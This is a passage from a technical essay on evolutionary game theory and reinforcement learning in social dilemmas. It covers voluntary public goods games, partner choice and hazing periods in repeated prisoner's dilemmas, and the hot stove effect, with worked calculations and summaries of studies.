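The outside payoff does not appear in this formula because it affects contributors and free-riders equally. When nobody abstains, the difference is 1 − r/N, which is positive. When almost everybody abstains, nearly every group that forms is a pair, and in a pair contributing earns more than free-riding only if r is above 2. Hauert and colleagues prove that free-riders earn more than contributors at every level of abstention if r is at or below 2, but that contributors earn more once enough of the population abstains if r is above 2.

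Participation depends on f, the fraction of participants who contribute. A group earns (r − 1)f per head, so participation grows when f is above σ/(r − 1) and shrinks when it is below.

One of the paper's examples has N = 5, r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, which puts that threshold at 62.5%. When almost everyone abstains and most of the few participants contribute, participants earn more than abstainers, so others copy them and participation grows. But free-riders earn more than contributors, so the contributing fraction keeps falling. Once it drops below 62.5%, participants earn less than 0.5 on average and people start to drop out. The population returns to universal abstention from every starting mix of the three choices.

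Universal abstention is attracting in this case but not stable, because a handful of contributors can set off another burst of participation before everyone drops out again. Members also earn less when they all abstain (0.5 each) than they would if they all contributed (0.8 each).

With r above 2, the population circles forever around a balance point where all three choices earn the same, without spiralling towards it or away from it. For N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the formula above puts that point at about 46% abstaining, 27% contributing and 27% free-riding. The farther from this point the population starts, the larger its loop, and on a large loop almost everyone abstains for long periods.

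Over a full cycle, each of the three choices earns an average of σ. The option to abstain saves the population from universal free-riding, where everyone gets 0, but in the long run its members do no better than if the shared plot did not exist. Oddly, a more productive plot also supports more free-riders. Participants must average σ and they earn (r − 1)f per head, so the contributing fraction f must average σ/(r − 1), which is a half when r = 3 and a third when r = 4. Hauert and colleagues conclude that a higher outside payoff or a smaller N would do more than a higher r to raise the contributing fraction or cooperation overall. A larger N also leads to more abstention. With N = 10 instead of 5, the balance point for r = 3 moves from 46% abstaining to about 76%, because more people have to stay away before the groups are small enough.

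Even with the same payoffs, these loops depend on the details of the copying rule, and Hauert and colleagues call the dynamics "highly degenerate". If members always copy anyone who earns more, however small the difference, simulated populations settle into oscillations of a regular size. If members instead switch to the current best reply, the loops become a spiral that ends at the balance point.

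### Small populations and punishment

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) instead studied a population of 100 whose members copy successful ones and only rarely try something new, with the same values as in the example above (N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1). Such a population consists almost entirely of one type at a time, until the next type in the cycle eventually appears and takes over. It spent 48% of the time with everyone abstaining, 39% with everyone contributing and 13% with everyone free-riding. The population keeps cycling, but at a random moment it would most likely appear to have settled on one choice.

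The paper focuses mainly on a fourth type, the punisher, who contributes and then fines each free-rider in the group 1, at a cost of 0.3 per fine. When everyone had to take part, the population spent practically all of its time free-riding. With the option to abstain, it spent 72% of the time with everyone punishing and only 9% with everyone abstaining. Group size is again the reason, because a rare punisher in a large group of free-riders must pay for many fines, but when most people abstain, groups are small and punishing costs little.

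Hauert and his co-authors then let punishers fine abstainers as well. In their model, this raised abstention from 9% to 28% and cut the punishers' share from 72% to 40%. Fining abstainers protects a population of punishers once it exists, but it makes it harder for punishers to spread among abstainers, which is where they would otherwise get their start.

### A test with people

*Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) tested the predicted cycle on 280 students in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six members of a group. Each of the six could take €1.25 or join the game, and those who joined could contribute €1.25 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.6 and divided it among those who had joined. A student who joined alone received the same €1.25 as for staying out, as in Hauert's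 model.

For the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented decisions that made one of the three choices look the most common. The students' real decisions in round eight followed the predicted pattern. Groups that had seen mostly contributors mostly free-rode, those that had seen free-riders abstained, and those that had seen abstainers contributed. The screen showed real decisions for the remaining 50 rounds. When the most frequent choice changed from one round to the next, it changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite direction.

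Averages across all groups did not show these cycles, because the groups went through them at different times. From about the 20th honest round, the average shares were nearly constant, at roughly 32% abstaining, 30% contributing and 38% free-riding. The cycles became visible when the researchers lined the groups up at similar points.

The students abstained about a third of the time, less than the theory's prediction of at least 42%. Those who joined contributed 43% of the time, somewhat more than the predicted 38% (σ/(r − 1), with σ = 1 and r = 3.6). Free-riders earned €1.46 on average, more than the €1.25 paid for abstaining. Contributors averaged €1.32, which was not significantly different from the payoff for abstaining.

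This is good evidence for the order of the cycle but weaker evidence about how people learn. The screen showed everyone's decisions and payoffs, so students could have copied the highest earner or worked out the best reply themselves, and both lead round the cycle in the same direction. The experiment also used a single value of r, well above 2, so it did not test the more striking prediction that people would give up the game altogether when r is lower.

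### Learners that score every option

Bladon and Galla (2011), in *Learning to play public good games*, replaced the copying population with a fixed group of individual learners. Each learner keeps a score for every action and updates all three scores, including those of the actions it did not take:

$$q_s \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,q_s + u_s$$

u_s is the payoff action s would have earned against the others' actual moves, so the learner observes its foregone payoffs. It then picks an action by softmax over these scores, with temperature 1/β.

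The parameter λ is memory loss. With λ = 0, every past round counts equally, and with λ = 1, only the latest update matters. At values in between, rounds gradually lose weight as they get older. A round loses half its weight after about 140 updates at λ = 0.005, and after about 6,900 at λ = 0.0001.

Memory loss also affects how strongly the learner favors the better action, because scores add up over time. If one action keeps earning 0.1 more than another, the gap between their scores grows to 0.1/λ. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.005, the better action is then about seven times as likely as the other. With λ = 1, the two are almost equally likely.

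Bladon and Galla set r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, the values from Hauert's example of a population that gives up the game. They first removed chance from the model by letting the learners see a very large number of rounds between updates. With three players and β = 0.1, they found three regimes:

- At λ = 0.001, the learners' probabilities spiral in towards a fixed point and stay there.
- At λ = 0.0001, they settle into a cycle in which contributing, free-riding and abstaining take turns as the most likely action.
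- At λ = 0.0000001, the cycle runs along the edges of the space of possible strategies. One action is almost certain for a long time, then the next one takes over.

Longer memory therefore makes these learners less settled. A likely reason is that new results change a long record slowly. A learner that has scored free-riding highly for thousands of rounds keeps free-riding well after the others have stopped contributing, and by the time its scores catch up, the others have changed strategy again. With λ = 0 and small steps, the rule becomes the replicator dynamic, which doesn't tend to settle either.

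In the fixed-point regime, Bladon and Galla find that players with low memory loss "mostly abstain", while those with high memory loss choose all three actions about equally often. Solving their equations for three players with λ = 0.005 and β = 0.1 gives about 47% abstaining, 31% contributing and 22% free-riding, so abstaining is the most common choice but makes up less than half of the moves. Abstention increases with group size. The mix at which all three actions earn the same has 46% abstention with three players and about 70% with five.

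Hauert's population abstained completely at the same r and σ, but the two models differ in how they treat a lone participant as well as in how agents learn. The difference in treatment is enough to explain why Bladon and Galla's learners keep playing, whatever the learning method contributes. Bladon and Galla apply the payoff formulas even when everybody else abstains, a choice they made mainly for mathematical convenience. A lone contributor then earns r − 1 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 for abstaining, so universal abstention is not an equilibrium and these learners cannot end up there. The dividing line at r = 2 also disappears, because contributing alone earns more than free-riding alone for any r above 1.

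Hauert's group criticised a model by James Fowler on the same point in its 2007 paper. The group argued that a model that lets a single contributor play alone leaves out the risk of contributing to a joint effort, where the return depends on other people. The right rule depends on the situation, because one person can farm a plot alone but a meeting needs at least two people.

The fixed point describes learning without randomness. When learners update after every round, their scores fluctuate with the moves they happen to observe. Simulations at λ = 0.005 show lasting, irregular cycles around the fixed point, although the version without randomness converges in the same setting. The swings are smaller in larger groups.

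Bladon and Galla compared the speed of these cycles with Semmann's experiment, in which students took about three rounds to complete a cycle. To reproduce such fast cycles, the model needed β = 2 and λ = 1, which made learners react strongly and only to the latest update. Bladon and Galla do not claim that these values are realistic for people.

Agents facing the same payoffs can also learn different responses depending on how well connected they are. In one version of the game, a central player is connected to every player on a surrounding ring, and each ring player is also connected to its neighbours. As the ring grows, the central player free-rides more and the ring players abstain more.

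### Q-learners on a grid

In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put 10,000 agents on a 100 by 100 grid whose edges wrap around. In every round, each agent starts a game with its four nearest neighbours and learns only from the payoff of that game. The outside payoff is 1. The agents learn with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 and explore 1% of the time.

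An agent's Q-table has three states: its neighbours include more contributors than free-riders, equal numbers of each, or fewer contributors. With three actions per state, the table has nine entries. The states are so coarse that an agent whose neighbours all abstain is in the same state as one with two contributors and two free-riders as neighbours, although the best action differs.

The researchers raised r step by step and recorded where contributors began to survive. They compared three models:

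| How agents adapt | Can they abstain? | Contributors appear at r of about |
|---|---|---|
| Copying neighbours | No | 4.59 |
| Q-learning | No | 3.29 |
| Q-learning | Yes | 2.02 |

In the copying model, the probability that an agent adopts a neighbour's choice rises steeply with the neighbour's payoff advantage. If all copiers updated at once, as the Q-learners do, the first threshold would rise to about 4.80.

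When r is below 2.02, abstainers dominate the voluntary game. Above it, contributors appear together with free-riders, who never make up more than about 20% of the population. Some agents still abstain even as r approaches 5, and Zheng and colleagues credit them with limiting the number of free-riders.

The threshold is probably close to 2 because a lone contributor earns r − 1, which exceeds the outside payoff of 1 once r passes 2. The paper's payoff tables use this rule. At r = 2.11, an agent whose neighbours all abstain earns 1.11 by contributing. Exploration may explain part of the gap between 2 and the threshold. Each abstaining neighbour free-rides by chance about once in 300 rounds, which slightly lowers a lone contributor's expected payoff and raises the break-even point to about 2.01.

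Hauert's analysis also has a threshold at r = 2, but for a different reason. There, it is the point at which contributing beats free-riding in a pair, whatever the outside payoff. Here, it is the break-even point for a lone contributor, 1 + σ, which equals 2 only because σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, the break-even point would fall to 1.5, while Hauert's threshold would stay at 2. Running the grid model at σ = 0.5 would show which threshold matters for Q-learners.

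The calculation also changes what abstention below the threshold means. A contributor can earn at most r − 1, even if all her neighbours contribute. So when r is below 2 and σ = 1, contributing is always worse than abstaining, and free-riding earns nothing once the contributors have gone. These Q-learners therefore abstain from a game that is not worth playing for anyone, whereas Hauert's population at r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5 abstains even though everyone would earn more if they all contributed than if they stayed out.

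### How much of the difference is due to Q-learning?

The fall from 4.59 to 3.29 is the difference between two ways of adapting in the same compulsory game. Copying agents can keep contributions going only in clusters, where contributors mostly meet each other. The Q-learners' contributions are scattered across the grid. Zheng and colleagues trace them mainly to agents with more free-riders than contributors around them. Such an agent usually free-rides, but it also learns that a neighbourhood without any contributors yields nothing, and its estimate for contributing occasionally rises above its estimate for free-riding.

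The fall from 3.29 to 2.02 comes from adding the option to abstain. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, Hauert and Szabó (2003) compared compulsory and voluntary games on grids and found that this option also lowers the threshold for copying agents. In a grid model where copying agents play with eight neighbours instead of four, contributors survive for any r above 1 + σ, which is again 2 when σ = 1. The threshold in the compulsory game is about 3.9. Comparing 4.59 with 2.02 therefore mixes the effect of the learner with that of the option. With abstention available, copying and Q-learning may have almost the same threshold.

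The agents differ more clearly in how they behave above it. Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, describe the same rock-paper-scissors cycle among copying agents on a grid. Changes of choice can travel across the grid as waves. These waves disappear under Q-learning. Copying spreads a choice from one agent to the next, so neighbours tend to change one after another, whereas each Q-learner has its own table and history.

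The share of agents choosing each action levels off, even though individual agents don't settle on one. Zheng's group followed one agent's table, in which the estimate for contributing kept moving above and below the estimate for abstaining, and the order of all three actions kept changing. The steady shares come from thousands of agents changing their preferred action at different times, much as the steady averages across Semmann's groups did.

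In one run that the paper traces in detail, the agents begin with random choices, and abstaining has the highest payoff. Abstention rises for about 10,000 rounds, until it is the most common action in all three states. By then free-riders have almost vanished, so an agent that tries contributing is likely to earn r − 1 instead of being exploited. Contributors spread again, and the run ends with roughly equal numbers of contributors and abstainers. If the run had been stopped at round 10,000, it would have looked as if the agents had learned not to play.

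The turnaround is slow because these agents, unlike Bladon and Galla's, learn the payoff from contributing only by contributing. An agent that prefers to abstain contributes by chance about once in 300 rounds, or about 33 times in 10,000 rounds, and these trials are spread over different states and neighbourhoods.

### Where a better game produces less cooperation

As r rises from about 2.13 to 2.50, the share of contributors falls, the share of free-riders grows, and abstainers stay at around half of the population.

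To explain this, Zheng and colleagues counted the neighbourhoods in which abstaining pays more than either alternative. By the payoff formulas, this set stays the same between r = 2 and r = 2.5, where abstaining pays best exactly when at least one neighbour free-rides and contributors do not outnumber free-riders. The first neighbourhood leaves the set at r = 2.5, because a free-rider whose neighbours are two contributors and two free-riders then earns 2r/5, equal to the outside payoff.

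So within the range, a higher r gives agents no new reason to stop abstaining, but it raises the reward for free-riding where there are contributors to exploit. In the learners' tables, the estimated value of free-riding rises above that of abstaining, and the gap grows. The paper argues that agents then waver between the two, which makes their neighbours' rewards harder to predict and expected future rewards a less reliable guide.

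Some evidence for this explanation comes from varying the discount factor, γ. Outside the range, at r = 2.05 and r = 2.66, agents that gave more weight to the future contributed more. Inside it, contributions were highest at an intermediate γ. However, the researchers did not measure unpredictability separately or remove it to see whether the dip would go away.

Other studies suggest that such results depend on what the agents can observe. Zhang, An and colleagues (2024) earlier studied Q-learners in the voluntary game who knew only their own last action, and varied the outside payoff. According to Zheng and colleagues, the number of contributors in that model became steady when r was large and the outside payoff small, while the share of free-riders again did not change in a simple way with r. The later review by Zheng and colleagues also mentions a model in which agents use Q-learning to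 decide whether to take part, and those who take part choose their action by social learning.

In the grid model, contributors disappear from both the voluntary and the compulsory game when agents forget too quickly (high α) or give too little weight to future payoffs (low γ). Everyone in the compulsory game then free-rides and earns nothing, whereas the agents that stop contributing in the voluntary game abstain instead. Free-riders stay rare in the voluntary game at every combination of α and γ that the researchers tried.

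## Leaving a partner instead of leaving the game

An agent that abstains is safe from exploitation, but it gives up whatever it could have gained by playing. It gives up less if it only leaves its partner, because it can keep playing with someone else.

A hypothetical language school pairs its students for a weekly conversation exchange that nobody can skip. Each student either prepares something (cooperates) or turns up with nothing (defects). The payoffs are those of the stamp swap: each student gets 3 if both prepare and 1 if neither does, and if only one prepares, that student gets 0 and the other gets 5. After each exchange, either student can ask for a new partner. One request splits the pair, and the school then randomly re-pairs the students from all the split pairs.

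That last rule separates leaving from abstaining. With 20 students, ten exchanges take place every week, regardless of what the students have learned. Leaving brings no outside payoff, so it is worth only as much as the next partner. It works as a sanction because a student who turns up unprepared may lose a partner who would have kept preparing. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (2016) also distinguishes leaving from abstaining in its account of earlier models.

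### Learning whom to keep

In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) had 20 Q-learners play this game in episodes of 20 rounds. In each round, an agent decides whether to keep its partner and then whether to cooperate. For both decisions, it sees only its current partner's last move, even when the partner is new and made that move against another agent. The agents don't know which round it is, so they can't learn to defect in the last one.

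An agent that plays Tit-for-Tat copies its partner's last move. One that plays Out-for-Tat stays with its partner after cooperation and leaves after a defection. Agents can also ignore their partner's last move and always cooperate, always defect, always stay or always leave. Leung and Turrini identified each agent's strategy by checking which action had the higher value in its Q-table for each state.

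During the first 500 episodes, the agents learned to defect and changed partners most of the time. A few cooperators still found each other, and by episode 100 some of them were earning 60 points per episode, the most that both partners can earn at once. Between episodes 500 and 3,000, more agents learned to stay, either always or only with cooperators, though most still defected. By episode 20,000 these two rules for staying dominated, and mutual cooperation was overtaking mutual defection. At episode 100,000 nearly 80% of the agents cooperated, and in longer runs the share steadied at about 85%. When the program re-paired the agents at random instead, they quickly learned to defect.

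The agents learned whom to keep before they learned to cooperate. Leung and Turrini explain that staying with a cooperator is good for any agent, and leaving a permanent defector does no harm, because an agent can get at most 1 per round with such a partner and at least that much with any replacement. Tit-for-Tat is harder to learn, since defecting in return can hurt the agent that does it. Once most agents leave defectors, a defector can't keep exploiting the same cooperator, and cooperating becomes worthwhile. When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat on all agents from the start, cooperation grew faster but reached a similar level, so having to discover the rule mainly slowed the agents down.

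The agents did have one considerable advantage, which was that a new partner knew their last move. If an agent defected and then switched partners, a Tit-for-Tat player would defect against it in their first round together.

### Meeting strangers

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removes that reputation, so an agent chooses its first move with a new partner without any information about them. After each game, it sees what the partner did and decides whether to stay. It keeps separate Q-values for the first round of a partnership and for all later rounds, so it can treat new and existing partners differently. The payoffs, the 20 agents and the 20-round episodes are unchanged. The learning rule differs slightly in that each Q-value moves towards the total reward the agent actually collected by the end of the episode.

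| Episodes | First round with a new partner | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | Agents learn to defect, then mostly stay | Strategies still immature; much leaving |
| 100 to 10,000 | Defect, then mostly stay | More defection; agents leave always or after a defection |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Defect, then mostly stay | Out-for-Tat becomes the most common rule for leaving |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Defect, then mostly stay | Cooperating always and Tit-for-Tat replace permanent defection |
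| After 1 million | Defect, then mostly stay | Cooperation stabilises, at about 75% by episode 5 million |

An agent has reason to stay with a partner that has just defected, because a replacement would almost certainly defect too, and the agent has at least observed its current partner's last move. A sizeable group learned a less friendly strategy of staying with defectors and leaving cooperators. Such an agent takes 5 from a naive newcomer, then avoids retaliation by moving on to a partner with no information about it.

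For cooperation to start after a first round of mutual defection, one player also has to forgive the other. Two Tit-for-Tat players would keep copying each other's defection until one tried cooperation by chance. A partner that always cooperates can end this cycle by accepting a payoff of 0 in round two, provided it then stays. This may be why the final population contained both types.

At the end of training, about a quarter of the agents still switched partners in each round. New pairs mostly defect, so this turnover would account for most of the missing cooperation.

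### The hazing period

The agents' habit of defecting against strangers has a basis in equilibrium theory. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, recall that no equilibrium has everyone cooperating from the first round when players can leave freely and know nothing about new partners. If everyone cooperated from the first round, an agent could defect, leave, and do the same to the next partner, earning 5 in every round instead of 3.

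Suppose instead that everyone defects for the first h rounds of a partnership, cooperates from then on, and leaves any partner who breaks this pattern. Agents that follow it earn 3 per round in the long run. An agent that defects as soon as its partner begins to cooperate gets 1 for h rounds, then 5, and then has to start again with someone new.

| Opening rounds of mutual defection (h) | Average payoff from defecting and leaving | Average payoff from staying |
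|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

Every new partnership begins with these opening rounds, known as a hazing period, which lowers the payoff from leaving. With one hazing round, the gain from defecting equals the later loss, so an agent that values the present even slightly more than the future will defect and take the 5. With two rounds, a defecting agent gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so it should stay if 2γ + 2γ² is more than 2, or γ is above about 0.62. With an unlimited hazing period, the threshold falls to 1/2, the same as for grim trigger in the ordinary game.

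Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, give the general condition for very patient players: what an agent loses by going through the hazing again must exceed what it gains by deviating. They also point out that no harsher punishment would help, because the offender would simply leave. Hazing doesn't have to mean outright hostility, though. In one of their examples, mutual defection pays each player 4, a modest form of cooperation 5 and full cooperation 8. A plan of one round of defection, one of modest cooperation and full cooperation from then on makes a restart cost 4 + 3 = 7, while deviating from full cooperation gains only 6. (If the partners' roles differ, they may need different amounts of hazing, as *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) notes.)

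Economists often call the opening rounds a "trust-building phase". Graser and colleagues concede that this is a strange name for a series of defections, but explain that the players build trust by staying with their partners.

In Graser and colleagues' simulations, the option to leave increased cooperation overall, despite the compulsory bad start. Across a wide range of payoffs and continuation probabilities, average cooperation in an evolving population of 100 was 42% higher when players could leave, though they stress that the exact figure depends on the range. One reason is that partners who stay together tend to be equally reliable. Another is that leaving gives a population of defectors an additional route to cooperation. Players who defect and then leave earn the same as other defectors, so they can take over by chance. Once they have, a newcomer has an advantage if it defects, stays,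 and then cooperates with a partner that also stayed, because two such newcomers recognise each other by staying.

### Why one round of defection was enough

By this calculation, the agents in the 2026 experiment should not have ended up cooperating. They could treat only the first round differently from the rest, and Russell and colleagues note that plans of length two have no cooperative equilibrium at these payoffs if a deviation simply restarts the sequence. The researchers attribute the cooperation to the agents' varied strategies and learned rules for leaving.

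A small change to the calculation shows how variety can help. Suppose a new partner cooperates in round two only with probability q, because some partners are defectors or Tit-for-Tat players still answering the first defection. An agent that defects in both rounds and leaves then averages

$$\frac{1 + 5q + (1-q)}{2} = 1 + 2q.$$

This equals 3 when q = 1, but only 2.5 when q = 0.75. An agent with a cooperative partner should therefore keep it, because the next one may be worse. The advantage shrinks as more of the population becomes cooperative, which may be one reason cooperation stopped well short of 100%.

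Russell and colleagues also let the agents treat the first round, the second round and all later rounds differently. The agents learned to defect in the first two rounds, which is the minimum in the table above. Mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of strategies, which makes it harder for agents to learn which ones work best in the long run. Defecting for an extra round with every new partner would also lower the figure.

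### Which hazing periods populations reach

Equilibrium calculations show which plans can last but not whether a population will adopt them. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies this for an infinite population that follows the replicator dynamic. Each member plays a fixed sequence of m moves and then keeps repeating the last one. When two paired members' moves differ, both start again from the first move. Unlike the Q-learners, they restart with the same partner, so restarting doesn't let a member leave a bad one.

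For very patient players, the paper gives the exact minimum number of opening defections. Writing T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, it is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{T-R}{R-P} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 this gives two. After these, any mixture of moves is stable as long as the last one is cooperation. Sequences of three moves therefore have one stable cooperative plan (defect, defect, cooperate), and sequences of seven moves have 16. Permanent defection is always stable too.

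Where the population ends up depends on where it starts. Call members who defect until the last move and then cooperate "late cooperators". For these payoffs, the population can end in permanent defection only if permanent defectors initially outnumber late cooperators by more than

$$\varphi = 2\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{m-1}) - 2$$

to one. For m = 3 and γ = 0.9, φ is 1.42. If all starting mixes are equally likely, 41% of them lead to permanent defection and the rest to late cooperation. For m = 7 and γ = 0.99, at most 9% lead to permanent defection. The share goes to zero as sequences get longer and players more patient.

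But longer sequences also make the population less likely to reach the best plan, which has the shortest sufficient hazing period. Suppose one member starts to cooperate in round three and another in round four. When they meet, both get 1 in each of the first two rounds. In round three the earlier cooperator gets 0 and the later one gets 5, and they start again. The earlier cooperator averages 0.67 per round and the later one 2.33. When each is paired with its own kind, both eventually earn 3 per round, so cooperating earlier brings only a brief advantage. In simulations from 100,000 random starting mixes with m = 7, the plans reached most often had longer hazing periods than the best plan.

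### Leaving helps only if partners differ

If everyone cooperates equally often, leaving achieves nothing because a new partner is no better than the old one. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) makes this precise for agents that adjust their probability of cooperating directly instead of estimating the value of each action. These agents follow a rule set by the researchers for when to leave, rather than learning one.

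Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. In an episode of two rounds, the average advantage of cooperating over defecting is

$$b \cdot \mathrm{Var} - 2c,$$

where Var is the variance of the cooperation probabilities across the population. The agent pays c in each of the two rounds. Under Out-for-Tat, cooperating in round one lets it keep a cooperative partner for round two, and this is worth more when partners differ more. If pairs always stay together or always split, the variance term disappears and the population converges to defection. Surprisingly, keeping only pairs of mutual defectors together works as well as Out-for-Tat in the two-round case. An agent that defects may then be stuck with a partner who also defected, while one that cooperates always gets a new partner drawn at random from the whole population.

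In simulations with 1,000 agents, Out-for-Tat split the population into a cooperating cluster and a defecting one. These agents faced a much milder dilemma than the Q-learners, with b = 3 and c = 0.1, so defecting on a cooperator yielded 3.1 instead of 3. By the formula, the variance still has to exceed 0.067. The starting population in the main simulations had a variance of 0.05, so chance differences in what agents learned probably added the rest. Even when every agent began with a 50% probability of cooperating, a higher learning rate produced a cooperating cluster, because larger steps in response to random experiences made the agents' probabilities diverge.

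### How much depends on the set-up

Both Q-learning experiments used small populations, where an agent that leaves may get its old partner back. If four agents are looking for partners, the chance is one in three. This probably did not drive the 2024 result, because Leung and Turrini also tried 40 and 60 agents and found practically no difference. Another effect does not depend on population size. Late in training, permanent defectors made most of the decisions to leave, so they were overrepresented in the pool that an agent entered when it left its partner. Cooperation may still be harder in larger populations when agents have no information about strangers, but Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, report robust cooperation across population sizes with as few as one outside observer per game.

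Removing information also made learning far slower. Five million episodes amount to 100 million rounds per agent, 50 times as many as the first 100,000 episodes of the 2024 experiment. At one exchange a week, the language students would need almost two million years to play that many rounds. Someone who stopped the 2026 experiment after 10,000 episodes, or 200,000 rounds, would have concluded that the agents had learned to defect.

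How agents explore may also matter. Both experiments used softmax choice, so agents rarely left a good partner by mistake once the estimated values were far apart. With a fixed exploration rate, they would keep making such mistakes. If each partner leaves by accident in 5% of rounds, a pair lasts about ten rounds on average. Leung and Turrini name this as a possible weakness of their result and leave it for future work.

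Cooperation can survive some accidental separations in theory. *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* (2020) cites a result by Křivan and Cressman for populations in which everyone leaves defectors. Cooperators and defectors can stably coexist if two cooperators expect to stay together for more than ((b + c)/(b − c))² rounds, where b is the benefit of cooperation and c is its cost. This threshold is 4 rounds if the benefit is three times the cost and 25 if it is one and a half times the cost. In the restart model, Russell and colleagues find that cooperation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can remain stable if fewer than half of all rounds end in an accidental restart. Neither result shows that Q-learners would learn to cooperate despite these separations.

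### If leaving meant sitting out

In both experiments, an agent that leaves has a new partner by the next round. Suppose instead that both members of a split pair have to wait k rounds and receive L in each of them. An agent that defects in the first round and leaves then earns 5 + kL over k + 1 rounds. For patient agents, this is worse than permanent cooperation if

$$k\,(3 - L) > 2.$$

One round of waiting is enough if L = 0, two if L = 1 and three if L = 2. Waiting could therefore replace the hazing period, and partners could cooperate from the start.

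However, the victim of a defection would have to wait too. Early in training, when nearly everyone defects, an agent that stays with its partner gets 1 per round. If it leaves after every game and spends the next round waiting, earning nothing, it averages 0.5. Agents would then learn to stay with defectors, whereas Out-for-Tat spread in the 2024 experiment because there was no penalty for leaving. Such a penalty might make cooperation easier to maintain but harder to reach, though neither experiment tested this.

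If L = 2, waiting pays more than mutual defection, so agents surrounded by defectors would do best to leave after every game. If each wait lasted nine rounds, they would play one round in ten and average 1.9 per round, close to the 2 they could get by always abstaining in the repeated optional prisoner's dilemma.

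## A learner that gives up a game worth playing

An agent can stay out of a game it would have benefited from playing because its first few rounds happened to go badly and it never went back. An agent surrounded by defectors, by contrast, has good reason to stay out.

Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that once a cat has jumped on a hot stove, it won't jump on any stove again, even a cold one (retold in Fujikawa, 2009, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

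A learner that underrates a game stops playing it, so it gets no new results that could correct its estimate. If it overrates the game, it keeps playing, and the disappointing results lower its estimate. Underestimates therefore persist, even if both errors are equally common at first. Denrell and March conclude that learning favours safe and familiar options over risky and new ones. A risky option is more likely than a steady one to begin with a misleading loss, and a new one may look worse at first than it is.

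### The quitting example

A baker can rent a market stall for 1 a day. On half of all days she sells bread for 4, and on the other half she sells nothing. A day at the stall brings +3 or −1, which averages +1, while a day at home brings 0. She goes to market on the first day, when she has no results yet, and after that only when her average result there is 0 or higher.

Her running total starts at 0, and she quits when it first reaches −1. Her average from the stall is then below 0, and days at home do not change it, so she stays at home forever, although she is free to return.

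Let x be the probability that the total ever falls to one below its current level. Half of the time, this happens on the next market day. Otherwise the total rises by 3 and must then fall by 4. It can only fall one step at a time, and each step has the same probability x, so a fall of 4 has probability x⁴. This gives

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x^4, \quad\text{or}\quad (x-1)(x^3+x^2+x-1) = 0.$$

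The equation has two positive roots, 1 and about 0.544, and x is the smaller one. The probability of a one-step fall within n days is 0 for n = 0. If it is at most the smaller root for some n, the equation implies that the same is true for n + 1. The probability therefore never exceeds the smaller root, however large n is, so x cannot be 1.

| When the baker quits | Probability | Her average at that point |
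|---|---|---|
| After day 1 | 50% | −1 |
| After day 5 | 3.1% | −0.2 |
| After day 9 | 0.8% | −0.11 |
| Later | 0.5% | Just below 0 |
| Never | 45.6% | Approaches +1 |

If many bakers followed this rule, more than half would end up at home, each having lost exactly 1 in total. Every baker would calculate her own average correctly, yet the mean of their final estimates for a day at the stall would be about −0.05, although the true value is +1.

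Now suppose the stall brings +1 or −3 instead, an average of −1. A lucky start may keep a baker going for a while, but each day at the market gives her more evidence, and she is certain to quit eventually. She lasts fewer than three days on average, because she loses an average of 1 a day and her total is never below −3 when she quits.

In the good market, a baker who survives the first week or two is fairly safe, because a long record is hard to overturn. Learners with a constant learning rate don't have this protection. If a Q-learner ignores the future (γ = 0) and has α = 0.1, fourteen losses in a row push its estimate below 0 even from the maximum of 3, because −1 + 4 × 0.9¹⁴ is about −0.08. Such a run is bound to come, on average within about 33,000 rounds, so without exploration this learner always ends up abstaining from a game worth +1 a round.

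### Learners that sample less but do not stop

Many learners react to bad results less drastically than the baker does. A firm disappointed by graduates of one university may hire fewer of them but still take some when its preferred candidates turn it down. Denrell (2020) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a bias remains even then.

In his model, a learner first observes k independent payoffs from a fixed distribution with mean u and calculates their average, x̄₁. It then observes n more, where n is at least 1 and is larger the higher the first average was. If x̄₂ is the average of all the payoffs, its expected value is

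$$E[\bar{x}_2] = u + k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar{x}_1,\ \frac{1}{k+n}\right).$$

The covariance is negative because a high first average leads to a large n, which makes 1/(k + n) small. The expected final average is therefore below u for any distribution. If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, more than half of the learners end up below u.

Suppose payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner samples two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. If the first average is +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first average is −1, the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but fewer samples follow a bad start to offset it, so the final average has an expected value of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below 0. With a standard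 deviation of 5, the expected value falls to −0.705.

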